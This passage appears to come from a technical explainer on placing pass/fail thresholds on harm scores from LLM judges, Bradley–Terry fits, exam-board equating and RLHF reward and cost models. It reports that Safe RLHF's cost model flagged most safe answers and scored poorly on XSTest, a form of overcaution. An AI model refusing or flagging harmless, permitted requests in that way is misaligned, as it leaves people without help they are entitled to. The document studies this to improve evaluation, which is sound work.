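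Microaggressions presumably make up far less than half of most inboxes. If 10 emails in 1,000 were harmful, a threshold at the middle of the ranking would flag 500, at least 490 of them wrongly. A fixed threshold with the same error rates as in the experiment would do better, flagging about 8 harmful emails and 200 harmless ones. Direct prompting would flag about 5 harmful emails and 10 harmless ones. Which of these two is preferable depends on how much harm a missed email does, but the comparison method no longer looks clearly better.

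The chance that a random harmful email ranks above a random harmless one is better evidence for the comparisons, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It was 0.88 for the Elo ratings and 0.75 for direct prompting. But direct prompting gave yes-or-no answers, which leave many emails tied and so lower its figure, and the experiment did not include a direct rating from 0 to 100 with an adjustable threshold. On a second dataset, of hate speech, the Elo method again had the higher accuracy, 0.86 against 0.78. The published figures imply that roughly two thirds of those texts counted as harmful, so the threshold was unusually easy to place there too.

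### Anchors with human labels

The most direct remedy is to include anchors in every batch and find the score that best separates the anchors people passed from the ones they failed.

Suppose the passed anchors score −1.5, −0.4, 0.3 and 1.2, and the failed ones score 0.9, 1.8 and 2.6. Cuts at 0.6 and 1.5 each misclassify one anchor. The cut at 0.6 fails the acceptable output at 1.2, while the cut at 1.5 passes the harmful one at 0.9, so most safety evaluators would choose 0.6.

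Anchors also correct for the changing unit, because a new judge stretches or squeezes the anchors' scores along with all the others, and the threshold moves with them.

This method assumes that the human labels are correct, which is least certain near the threshold. It also assumes that the judge ranks the anchors much as people do. The evaluator can check this second assumption with no extra data. If passed and failed anchors are thoroughly mixed on the scale, no threshold will separate them. Finally, the anchors must involve the same kind of harm as the new outputs. A privacy anchor can set the threshold for weapons only if the judge can compare the severity of a leaked address with that of a bomb recipe.

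### A curve from score to label

With more anchors, the evaluator can fit a curve that gives the chance of a "violating" label at each harm score:

$$P(\text{violating} \mid \theta) = \sigma(a + b\,\theta)$$

Here b determines how steeply the chance rises and a shifts the curve sideways. To fail every output whose chance of violating is at least t, the evaluator puts the cut at

$$\theta_t = \frac{\ln\frac{t}{1-t} - a}{b}$$

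If a is −2 and b is 2, the chance of a violation reaches 50% at a score of 1. An evaluator who wants to fail anything with at least a 10% chance of violating would set the cut at about −0.1. Using the curve to set the cut makes the accepted level of risk explicit, unlike choosing a score directly.

There is a neat way to see what the curve adds to the Bradley–Terry model. If b is 1, the threshold behaves like one more competitor in the tournament, with a score of −a, and each "violating" label counts as a win against it. Other values of b allow the human labels to be noisier or more consistent than the judge's verdicts. (Some cost models have a threshold at zero built into their training, a subject for the next section.)

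The main problem is the mix of anchors. Evaluators usually collect about as many violating anchors as harmless ones, because a random sample would contain hardly any violations, and a curve fitted to that mix overstates the chance of violation in ordinary traffic. If 5% of real outputs are violating, a standard correction lowers *a* by ln 19, or about 2.94, and moves the 50% point in the example from 1 to about 2.5. The correction assumes that the violating anchors resemble real violations and the harmless ones resemble real harmless outputs, so it won't be accurate if somebody picked the anchors because they were tricky.

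### Frozen anchors

When one fit includes both anchors and new outputs, each output's score depends slightly on what else is in the batch. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) removes this dependence in ranking whole systems that translate between Japanese and English.

The anchors are 20 models chosen from a pool of nearly 200, with win rates that run from about 2% to 96% in fairly even steps. Their translations and the verdicts among them are frozen. A new candidate translates 70 passages, and an LLM judge compares each translation with all 20 anchor versions, which makes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7. The Bradley–Terry fit uses only the frozen verdicts and the verdicts on this candidate. No two candidates enter the same fit, so one can't change another's score.

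Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same anchor set, the same judge with the same prompt and settings, and the same scoring code. Lin and Lensenmayer give the anchor set a version number, and scores from different major versions are not directly comparable. A safety team would need a similar system for tracking changes.

Freezing the anchors still doesn't create a pass mark. Scores run from 0 to 10, but 5 only means average among the 21 models in the fit. A judge with a rubric rated 87.5% of one very small model's translations as at least adequate, yet the model ranked low, as small models like it lost to larger ones in direct comparison. In a safety test, the concern would instead be that an output is milder than most of the anchors but still unacceptable. The anchors would therefore also need human labels, with several of them near the threshold.

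Moving this design from translation systems to single harmful outputs would raise some other problems:

- **Far fewer comparisons.** One output compared once with each of 20 anchors gets 20 verdicts instead of 1,400. If the anchors are evenly spread, the standard error of its score is about 0.55, so many outputs near the cut would remain uncertain.
- **Refusals.** JP-TL-Bench drops a pair if the judge declines to assess it. A judge of harmful outputs would probably refuse most often on the worst ones, so those refusals should go to a person.
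- **A zero that moves.** The benchmark centres its scores on the average of the anchors and the candidate, so each candidate shifts the zero a little. A safety team should fix its threshold relative to the anchors alone.

### Letting the judge answer "neither"

Another remedy is to let the judge choose neither item. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) wanted to move harmful items to the bottom of a social media feed. Their judge compared two items at a time and answered A, B or NONE. An item gained a point each time the judge named it as the more harmful one, and neither item gained a point from a NONE. They then sorted the feed by points. An earlier scoring rule gave each item half a point when there was no clear winner, which would have pushed harmless items down the feed just for being compared with other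 harmless items.

In the carpet example, a sensible judge would answer NONE every time, so all three answers would score zero. The nerve agent instructions would score points, a difference that forced choices don't show.

However, a harmful output can also end up with zero points. The mildest of the three nerve agent instructions would, because it would lose both of its comparisons. To distinguish it from a carpet answer, the evaluator has to keep the NONE verdicts or pair every output with one that is known to be harmless. In such a pair, NONE means that the judge considers the new output acceptable. This is effectively an absolute rating, so the judge's general severity no longer cancels out.

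Oak and colleagues tested the result as a ranking and set no cutoff. In feeds of 20 YouTube videos with six harmful ones, the first harmful video was on average in about third place before sorting. The best version of their method, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, moved it to about fifth place, and OpenAI's moderation classifier moved it to about fourth. A perfect ordering would have put it fifteenth. On hate speech, both their method and the classifier, which rates one text at a time, came close to a perfect ordering. The judge was an old model and saw only text about the videos, so a current model might do much better. The experiment shows that the NONE option can work in a ranking, but it doesn't show that the option puts the threshold where people would.

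### How exam boards carry a grade boundary

Exam boards have worked on a similar problem for about two decades. In England, students sit new papers every year, and some papers are harder than others. If 48 marks earned a grade B last year, the board has to find the mark that represents the same standard this year.

The usual approach to setting grade boundaries is mainly statistical. It keeps the share of students who get each grade roughly stable from year to year if the students' earlier results are similar. Senior examiners then read a few completed exam papers near the proposed boundary and judge whether each is worthy of the grade. *Improving awarding*, a report by Curcin, Howard and colleagues for the exams regulator Ofqual, describes the weaknesses of this check. The examiners make few judgements, within a narrow range of marks, and they already know what the statistics recommend.

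In 2005, Bramley proposed a way to use comparisons instead:

1. Judges compare scripts from both years without seeing the marks. They choose the better script, allowing for any difference in the difficulty of the papers.
2. A Bradley–Terry model puts all the scripts on one scale of quality.
3. For each year, a straight line relates the scripts' marks to their quality scores.
4. Last year's line converts the old boundary into a quality score, and this year's line converts that score back into a mark.

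Suppose the lines relating marks to the quality score θ are 40 + 8θ for last year and 37 + 8θ for this year. Last year's boundary of 48 marks corresponds to a quality score of 1, which corresponds to 45 marks this year. Last year's scripts act as anchors, and the arbitrary constant in the quality scores drops out because it shifts both lines together. The comparisons are used only to carry forward an earlier decision about what counts as a grade B.

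Bramley's method needs many comparisons per script. Benton, Cunningham and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining to statistical equating*, describe a cheaper version that skips the Bradley–Terry model. Each script appears in just one pair, with one script from each year. If d is the new script's mark minus the old script's mark, a logistic curve relates d to the chance that judges prefer the new script:

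$$P(\text{new script wins}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 d)$$

The curve crosses 50% at d = −β₀/β₁, the difference in marks at which the two scripts are equally good. In an example with 289 pairs of sociology scripts, it crossed at −2.6, so the new paper was nearly three marks harder. The method fails visibly when the judges' choices have little to do with the marks, because the curve is almost flat and its confidence band may never cross 50%. Benton and colleagues call this "flatlining". A Bradley–Terry analysis would still produce a boundary then, and somebody would have to notice that it was worthless.

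A safety team that changes its grader could use simplified pairs to find which of the new grader's ratings matches the old threshold. The team would compare last year's outputs, which have absolute ratings from the old grader, with this year's, which have absolute ratings from the new one. The method doesn't give individual outputs a new score, so the team would still have to sort them by their absolute ratings.

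### What the exam trials found

Ofqual's pilots covered four qualifications, and most exercises used between 6 and 20 expert judges. The English language exercises, with about 25 comparisons per script, produced reliable quality scores that correlated at 0.9 or more with the original marks. The English literature results were worse, with some low correlations and very wide confidence intervals. Boundaries for the highest and lowest grades were also less certain, which is discouraging for safety, where the threshold probably lies far out in the tail.

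The most instructive failure was "pinpointing", which concentrated the comparisons on scripts close to the boundary. It didn't produce convincing scales, and some of the resulting boundaries were implausible, even though it seems like an efficient use of judges' time. Curcin and colleagues concluded that comparisons should cover most of the range of marks. This suggests that triage shouldn't compare borderline outputs only with each other. The anchors, at least, should include some clearly harmless and some clearly harmful outputs.

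Benton, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement*, report 13 more pilots by the exam board OCR. They checked 36 boundaries estimated from judges' comparisons against those OCR had set. The differences ranged from −8% to +8% of the available marks and averaged −1%. Six were statistically significant, but in each case OCR's boundary was within two marks of the confidence interval. The estimated boundaries typically had a margin of error of about 5% of the marks either way. The simplified designs took about 30 hours of judges' time, compared with 46 to 139 hours for designs with many comparisons per script. OCR also used simplified pairs to help set boundaries for seven papers in autumn 2020, when the usual statistics were unavailable because of the pandemic.

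These results are less impressive than they look. None of the 36 official boundaries moved by more than three marks between the two years, and 12 didn't move at all. Leaving every boundary unchanged would therefore never have been more than three marks out, whereas the comparisons were sometimes out by about six. Benton and colleagues point out that agreement with the official boundaries shows only that a result is plausible, since the official boundaries may be wrong.

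A real test requires two papers whose difference in difficulty is already known. Benton and colleagues used two English literature essay questions, and some students had answered both. The marks showed that one question was harder by 9.3% of the available marks. Six judges, who didn't know this, compared 300 pairs of essays, and their choices implied a difference of 11.9% (confidence interval 6.8% to 17.0%). The method succeeded here, since assuming no difference would have been badly wrong.

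The largest test of this kind is less encouraging. For *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), Ofqual researchers ran 17 exercises with scripts from a national test whose versions have known difficulties. In English, the average error was less than 1 mark out of 25, but the versions were equally difficult, so assuming no difference would have produced no error. In mathematics, the average error was between 1 and 2 marks out of 50, and the versions differed by at most about 2 marks, hardly more than the error.

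The researchers also looked at the mathematics boundaries where the difference was more than 1.5 marks. When the new version was easier, the boundary should have risen, but the judges' choices lowered it slightly. When the new version was harder, simplified pairs gave about the right boundary, but designs that reused each script in many pairs adjusted too little. The judges seem to have been too impressed by good work on easy questions. Mismatched content may make this harder. *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* notes that an earlier study found a discrepancy in science, where the two papers covered largely different material.

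LLM judges would remove most of the cost of these exercises, but they might well share the bias, with the prompt taking the place of the paper's difficulty. A judge should assess how much harm an answer could do, but a frightening prompt may make even a careful answer look bad. If this year's prompts sound more alarming than last year's, the judge may overrate the harm in all of this year's answers. The old anchors would then produce a stricter threshold, although nobody had decided on one. The evaluator could detect this by having people label a sample of this year's outputs and checking whether the old cut still separates passes from failures.

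## Bradley–Terry in reward models and safety cost models

The methods so far need new comparisons for each new output. This is practical for a batch of borderline cases but not for training, where a developer may need a score for every answer the model produces. Developers therefore use the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network that reads an answer and predicts its score without new comparisons.

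### Replacing the table with a network

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit produces a table with one score per output. A reward model replaces the table with a function r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer. The function is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. In most reward models, a higher number means a better answer. A cost model works the same way, except that a higher number means a more harmful answer.

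The training data are pairs of answers, normally to the same prompt, with a verdict on each pair from a person or an LLM judge. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the observed verdict, so a small total loss is the same thing as a high likelihood. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13. If the two are level it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer is behind by 1 it is 1.31. Pairs that the network already separates well therefore have little influence on further training.

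Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons per item than leaderboards use. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison. If each answer were given its own separate score, as each model is on a leaderboard, that single win or loss would make the score infinite.

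A network can score an answer that nobody has compared with anything, because the same weights compute every score. If thousands of pairs show that answers with exact quantities tend to be more harmful, a cost model can give a high score to a new answer that contains them. Statisticians were already predicting Bradley–Terry scores from features of the competitors in 1973, and sports analysts do something similar for teams that have hardly played.

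Sun and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, the network's score gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Their result also suggests comparing answers that are fairly close in quality, but developers sometimes do the opposite. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) describes a reward model for text and images whose training data excluded pairs of equal or nearly equal quality because they are ambiguous. That may well help with ranking, but a safety team that excluded pairs of equal or nearly equal harmfulness would lose many of the comparisons that are most informative about borderline cases.

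### A separate constant for every prompt

A table of Bradley–Terry scores has one arbitrary constant, but a reward model can have a separate one for every prompt. Take any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and define new scores

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

For two answers to the same prompt,

$$r'(x, y^{+}) - r'(x, y^{-}) = r(x, y^{+}) + c(x) - r(x, y^{-}) - c(x) = r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})$$

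The loss depends only on this difference, so if both answers in every training pair share a prompt, r and r′ have the same loss, whatever c(x) is.

This doesn't matter for many uses. In best-of-n selection, for example, a model writes n answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Adding c(x) shifts all n scores equally, so the developer keeps the same answer.

A cost model trained only on pairs of answers to the same prompt could rank the answers to every prompt perfectly and still give no basis for a single threshold across prompts. Its training never compares answers to different prompts, so subtracting 5 from the cost of every answer to a prompt about nerve agents would leave the loss unchanged. All of those answers might then fall below the threshold and pass.

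### What shared weights do about it

Training can't set c(x) freely for each prompt in a real network, because changing the weights to lower the scores for one prompt usually changes the scores for others. Training therefore always ends with some particular set of constants, which may or may not mean anything.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, give the best evidence on this, though for helpfulness, not harm. They scored answers from two human-rated datasets, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, and measured how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts. On HelpSteer2, the human ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt beyond chance, but 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores lay between prompts. This means the models scored answers to some prompts systematically higher than answers to others.

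A fixed threshold is therefore less reliable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept the top 30% of answers in one half of the HelpSteer data. It kept a tolerable 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since HelpSteer2 draws on other sources, but an evaluator who saw only the scores couldn't tell.

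Even so, the constants carried useful information. The researchers kept the top 30% of HelpSteer answers across all prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separately generated answers. Subtracting pure noise should have improved the selection, but the average human rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the models were trained on pairwise preferences, and two of those had the largest drops. Apparently a network that learns what makes one answer better than another applies some of that knowledge across prompts, although nothing in the loss requires it to.

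For a safety threshold, "apparently" isn't good enough. There are three obvious ways to pin the constants down.

One is a penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which combines several reward models into an ensemble, adds a small multiple of the following term to the loss:

$$\big(r(x, y^{+}) + r(x, y^{-})\big)^2$$

This penalty favours scores that are centred on zero within each pair, and it makes the scores unique, which is all an ensemble needs. But a score of zero now means "about average for this prompt". Two sets of nerve agent instructions would be centred on zero just like two carpet answers, so the constants set by the penalty are useless for a threshold.

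Another solution is to compare answers to different prompts. If the judge decides whether a carpet answer is more harmful than a nerve agent answer, adding c(x) to one answer's score changes the loss. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant shared by all the scores remains undetermined, and anchors can fix it. Sun and colleagues found that comparisons across prompts also produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, mainly because two random answers to one prompt are often similar, so annotators make more mistakes. When they paired the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt, most of the advantage disappeared.

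The "annotator" in these experiments was another reward model, which also served as the standard of truth. If that model learned only from pairs with a shared prompt, its verdicts across prompts depend on its own arbitrary constants. The experimenters also measured success by best-of-n selection, which those constants don't affect, so the results are not evidence that a safety threshold across prompts would work.

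The last option is to use absolute ratings in training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical networks with and without information about each prompt's average rating. The larger network ranked answers within a prompt slightly better without the averages (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower. A developer who chose a cost model by its accuracy on pairs might therefore choose the wrong one for applying a threshold.

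### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry loss is more than a reward model needs. If the aim is to pick good answers, the exact size of a score gap is irrelevant, and the learned score r̂ only has to put answers in the same order as the true score r:

$$\big(\hat r(x_1, y_1) - \hat r(x_2, y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1, y_1) - r(x_2, y_2)\big) > 0$$

They call this order consistency. The Bradley–Terry model is one way to aim for it, and they propose a simpler one, which is to split up every pair, label each chosen answer 1 and each rejected answer 0, and train an ordinary binary classifier on the separate answers. The classifier estimates how likely an answer is to be chosen over a typical alternative, using only the answer itself. Its log-odds serve as the score.

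The comparison of Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers covered more than 12,000 experimental setups, with six base language models, two datasets of Anthropic prompts (one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness), and different amounts and qualities of annotation. Each reward model was judged by the answer it picked from 500 candidates. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance held up better as the share of wrong labels rose, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

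Expecting 90% of labels to be correct seems optimistic for verdicts about harm. In Safe RLHF, a project by researchers at Peking University, crowdworkers agreed with each other on only about two thirds of safety comparisons, though disagreement isn't the same as error. The classifier is therefore at least worth trying for anyone training a reward model for best-of-n selection.

The argument doesn't extend to thresholds. Suppose four answers have true costs of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 3, and the rule is to fail everything above zero. A model that gives them costs of 4, 5, 6 and 7 has the order exactly right, but the rule fails all four. An evaluator could correct this with anchors if the order is right across all prompts, but if it is right only within each prompt, there may be no single threshold that works for all of them.

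The classifier doesn't solve this by itself because its labels record only whether an answer won, although its output looks like an absolute judgement. Adding c(x) does change its loss, so the constants are no longer arbitrary. But if the training pairs share prompts, a score of zero means that the answer wins about half its comparisons with other answers to the same prompt, and the milder of two nerve agent answers is labelled "less harmful". To learn where the line is, a network needs labels that are defined relative to it.

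### A cost model with a line at zero

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) added such labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm.

Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime. They then ranked the answers to the same prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. Each prompt had between three and six answers, and every pair of them became a training example. The loss for one pair is

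$$\ell = -\log \sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log \sigma(s_w C_w) - \log \sigma(s_l C_l)$$

C_w is the cost of the more harmful answer and C_l is the cost of the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry comparison, and the other two are small when unsafe answers have costs above zero and safe answers have costs below it.

Dai and colleagues show that this is still a Bradley–Terry model. The threshold acts as one more competitor, as it does in the curve from score to label, and here that competitor is a virtual answer with a cost of zero. But the cost model learns its scores and the threshold together, whereas the curve is fitted after the scores are learned.

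The labels make the loss depend on c(x). If an unsafe answer has a cost of 1 and a safe one has a cost of −1, the comparison term is 0.13 and the two label terms add up to 0.63. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.13 but raises the label terms to 2.15, because the safe answer's cost is now wrongly positive.

If every answer to a prompt is unsafe, though, the labels push the costs above zero but don't determine how far above. A separate constraint has to stop the costs from growing, such as the small penalty on squared costs that Dai and colleagues used in the later rounds of training. The cost model therefore has a meaningful zero, but the distance from zero is less reliable, especially for prompts where all the labels agree.

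On test data, a cost model trained on all three rounds put 85.8% of answers on the correct side of zero, the line between safe and harmful, and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly. Ranking accuracy was lower partly because people also find these pairs hard to rank. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers from the language model being trained fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on the evaluation prompts. That drop doesn't measure how accurate the line is, because it reflects the whole procedure, including attacks by researchers to find new failures.

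The training rule is also weaker than a safety threshold applied to each answer. Ideally every answer would have a cost of zero or less, but that is hard to enforce, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. In the last two rounds the limit was −3. Nine answers at −4 and one at +5 would satisfy it, with an average of −3.1, although the answer at +5 is clearly unsafe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, but even a better rule depends on accurate costs.

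### Can comparisons push a safe answer over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the costs are often wrong for a structural reason. When a cost model compares two safe answers, it has to give one a higher cost. The number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of answers, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero.

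Their example has K answers and N = K(K−1)/2 comparisons. One type of answer is very safe, with a cost C₁ fixed at −0.9. The other is also safe but consistently judged more harmful, with an unknown cost C₂. The part of the loss that involves C₂ is

$$L(C_2) = -N\log\sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

Five answers give ten comparisons, and the best value of C₂ is about +0.1, so a safe answer ends up on the unsafe side.

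The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on holding C₁ at −0.9. In real training both costs can move, and lowering C₁ reduces every term that contains it. If the weights stay the same and the very safe answer also gets five labels, the total loss is about 8.6 at Pandit and colleagues' solution, 2.0 with costs of −4 and −2, and 0.1 with costs of −10 and −5. The last two pairs of costs put the answers in the correct order and on the safe side, and the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, so the comparisons and the labels don't conflict.

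The example also gives the labels too little weight. It counts each label once per answer, which makes five labels against ten comparisons. In Safe RLHF's loss, every comparison brings the labels of both its answers with it, so the labels grow as fast as the comparisons do. With that weighting, C₂ comes out at exactly half of C₁, which is negative even when C₁ stays fixed:

| Cost of the safer answer | Comparisons | Labels for the other answer | Best cost for the other answer |
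|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at −0.9 | 10 | 5 | about +0.1 |
| Fixed at −2 | 10 | 5 | about −0.5 |
| Fixed at −0.9 | 10 | 10 | −0.45 |
| Free | 10 | 5 | falls without limit, but stays above the safer answer |

The same holds for any number of answers that people labelled safe. If the highest cost among them is above zero, it has to fall. A comparison in which that answer was the more harmful one pushes its cost up with a slope of at most ½, because no other answer in the set has a higher cost, while the safe label in the same comparison pushes it down with a slope of more than ½. A floor under the scores doesn't change this, and neither does a penalty on squared costs, which also pulls positive costs down.

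Bounded scores can cause the failure if the labels also carry less weight than the comparisons. With Pandit and colleagues' weights and five answers, the lower bound would have to be above about −1.1 for the failure to occur. With six answers, the most that Dai and colleagues collected for a prompt, it would have to be above about −1.4. A strong enough penalty on large scores would have a similar effect.

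Shared weights are a more plausible cause. If the network relies mainly on alarming words, a safe answer that warns against a "dangerous and unethical" method looks much like an unsafe answer that recommends it, and the network can't lower the cost of one without lowering the cost of the other. Comparisons could make this worse if they led the network to rely more heavily on such words. But a classifier trained only on safe-or-unsafe labels would have trouble with the same answer, so the problem isn't specific to Bradley–Terry. Contradictory data could also be the cause, for instance if crowdworkers labelled an answer safe but ranked it as more harmful than one they had labelled unsafe.

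The paper's second numerical example puts the safe answer where Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one. This error makes Safe RLHF's loss appear to penalise a correctly ordered pair heavily. With the answers in the right places, the loss is about 0.44, not the 12.2 that the paper gives.

### What Pandit and colleagues measured

The measurements raise much more concern about Safe RLHF than the algebra does. Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model on 2,500 prompts and answers labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. They then used this model and Safe RLHF's cost model to grade answers to 1,000 prompts, and human experts checked the answers that each model had passed.

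| Source of the answers | Cost model | Answers it passed | Of these, safe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | 898 | 842 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |

Each model was right more than 90% of the time when it passed an answer. But at least 714 of Safe RLHF's own answers were safe, and its cost model passed only 86 of them, so it must have flagged at least 628 safe answers. In one typical mistake, it gave a score of 0.80, on the unsafe side, to a reply to a novelist who wanted a character to pick a lock. The reply said that picking a lock isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith or waiting, which is hardly more dangerous than answer A in the lock-picking example.

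The results were similar on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to test whether models overreact to alarming words. The new cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96 on the two sets of answers, close to the human verdicts, while Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32.

None of this shows that Bradley–Terry was the cause. The two cost models also differed in their training data and starting language models, and the new data deliberately included safe answers with sensitive words. To isolate the effect of the loss, somebody would have to train the same network on the same answers twice, once with the comparisons and once without.

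Dai and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that test and got the opposite result. When they replaced the cost model's output with a safety classifier's, the trained model's harmlessness improved much less. But the experiment measured how useful the scores were for training, and scores can be useful for training even when their zero is in the wrong place. More broadly, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) concludes that the benefits of pairwise losses are inconsistent when numerical ratings are available.

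The boundary a cost model learns between safe and unsafe outputs may not hold for new outputs. Safe RLHF's cost model was 85.8% accurate on data from its own annotators, but it rejected most of the safe answers in another group's test. A safety team that uses a cost model should therefore check it against fresh anchors, even if the model already sets the boundary at zero.

### Predicting a range of ratings

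Some newer reward models drop the single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the same complaint about Bradley–Terry scores, that they offer no trusted threshold for acceptance, and instead trains a language model to give a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The predicted chance that people prefer one answer to another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second:

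$$P(y^{+} \text{ preferred}) = \sum_{s=2}^{9} p(s \mid x, y^{+}) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p(t \mid x, y^{-})$$

A model that predicts a distribution of harm ratings would be useful for triage. Two answers might both have an average rating of 5, and a single score would treat them alike, even if one is almost certainly a 5 and the other is equally likely to be a 2 or an 8. With the distribution, an evaluator whose threshold is 7 could pass the first answer and send the second to a person, because the second has a 50% chance of being a violation according to the model.

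Ratings alone don't determine where the line between good and bad answers falls. If the model is certain that one answer deserves an 8 and the other a 7, the formula gives a probability of 1 that the first is better, and it gives the same probability for a 3 and a 2. The researchers therefore added labels of good, normal and bad, and trained the model to rate good answers between 7 and 9, normal ones between 4 and 6, and bad ones between 1 and 3.

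The labels improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26.7 percentage points for the original language model, 10.6 after training on comparisons, and 5.2 after training on both comparisons and labels. The labels didn't always improve ranking, and accuracy on one standard benchmark fell slightly at all four model sizes when they were added. The researchers attribute this drop to noise in the labels, which came largely from AI.

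They also tested the ratings on 100 answers that experts had chosen as clearly good and 100 as clearly bad. The model with labels rated most of the good answers 7 to 9 and most of the bad ones 1 to 3. That is reassuring, but the test left out the answers in between, which an evaluator of borderline cases would want to see. The training method may be unhelpful for those answers, since it is designed to push ratings towards the ends of each range.

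An ordinal scale also does not guarantee better decisions across prompts. WildReward-8B, another 2026 model, was trained on ordered levels of user satisfaction to make its scores comparable between prompts. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, the answers it selected were rated 3.24 on average, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range of the six ordinary reward models.

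## Position bias, wording effects and unstable verdicts

Harm scores and cost models both start from verdicts. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some wrong verdicts, but only if the errors are random and favour neither output. LLM judges often violate this condition. Their verdicts can depend on which output comes first (position bias) or on features unrelated to harm, such as an apology or a confident tone (wording effects). Judges can also be unstable, giving different answers to the same question.

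Unstable verdicts are the least worrying of these faults because they resemble the noise that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of this noise but doesn't correct a consistent bias.

### A term for the order

Statisticians can handle order effects by adding one term to the formula, much as they do for home advantage in sport. If the judge sees output i first and output j second,

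$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma)$$

A positive γ favours whichever output comes first, and a negative γ favours the second. If i comes second, the sign of γ changes.

Suppose γ is 1 and a new output is as harmful as an anchor. When the new output comes first, the judge calls it more harmful 73% of the time. If the evaluator always puts new outputs first, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit will place this output one unit above the anchor. That error is almost twice the standard error of 0.55 for an output compared once with each of 20 anchors. If γ were −1, the fit would place it one unit below the anchor, and an output that should fail could pass.

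Order terms of this size are common. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fits them for 15 judges that compared answers to factual questions. The term was +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8 (from a single set of 30 answers), +0.95 for GPT-5.1 and −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat. A judge with a term of −2.40 picks the second of two equally good answers about 92% of the time.

### Averaging both orders

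The simplest remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which combines verdicts from several LLM judges, does this before every Bradley–Terry fit. If output i is x units more harmful than output j, its average win rate is

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(x + \gamma) + \sigma(x - \gamma)\big]$$

For equally harmful outputs this is exactly 50%, so neither gains from its position. But the average also makes real gaps look smaller. With a γ of 1 and a true gap of 1, the more harmful output wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which a Bradley–Terry fit reads as a gap of 0.80. A stronger bias has a larger effect:

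| True gap | Gap after averaging, if the judge picks the first of two equal outputs 73% of the time | Gap after averaging, if it does so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.68 |

The compression is uneven. In the first column of results, two steps of 1 add up to 1.60, but a direct comparison across both steps gives 1.67, so no single set of scores can match all three comparisons, even with unlimited data. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that order-averaged verdicts usually don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, even when the verdicts in each order do.

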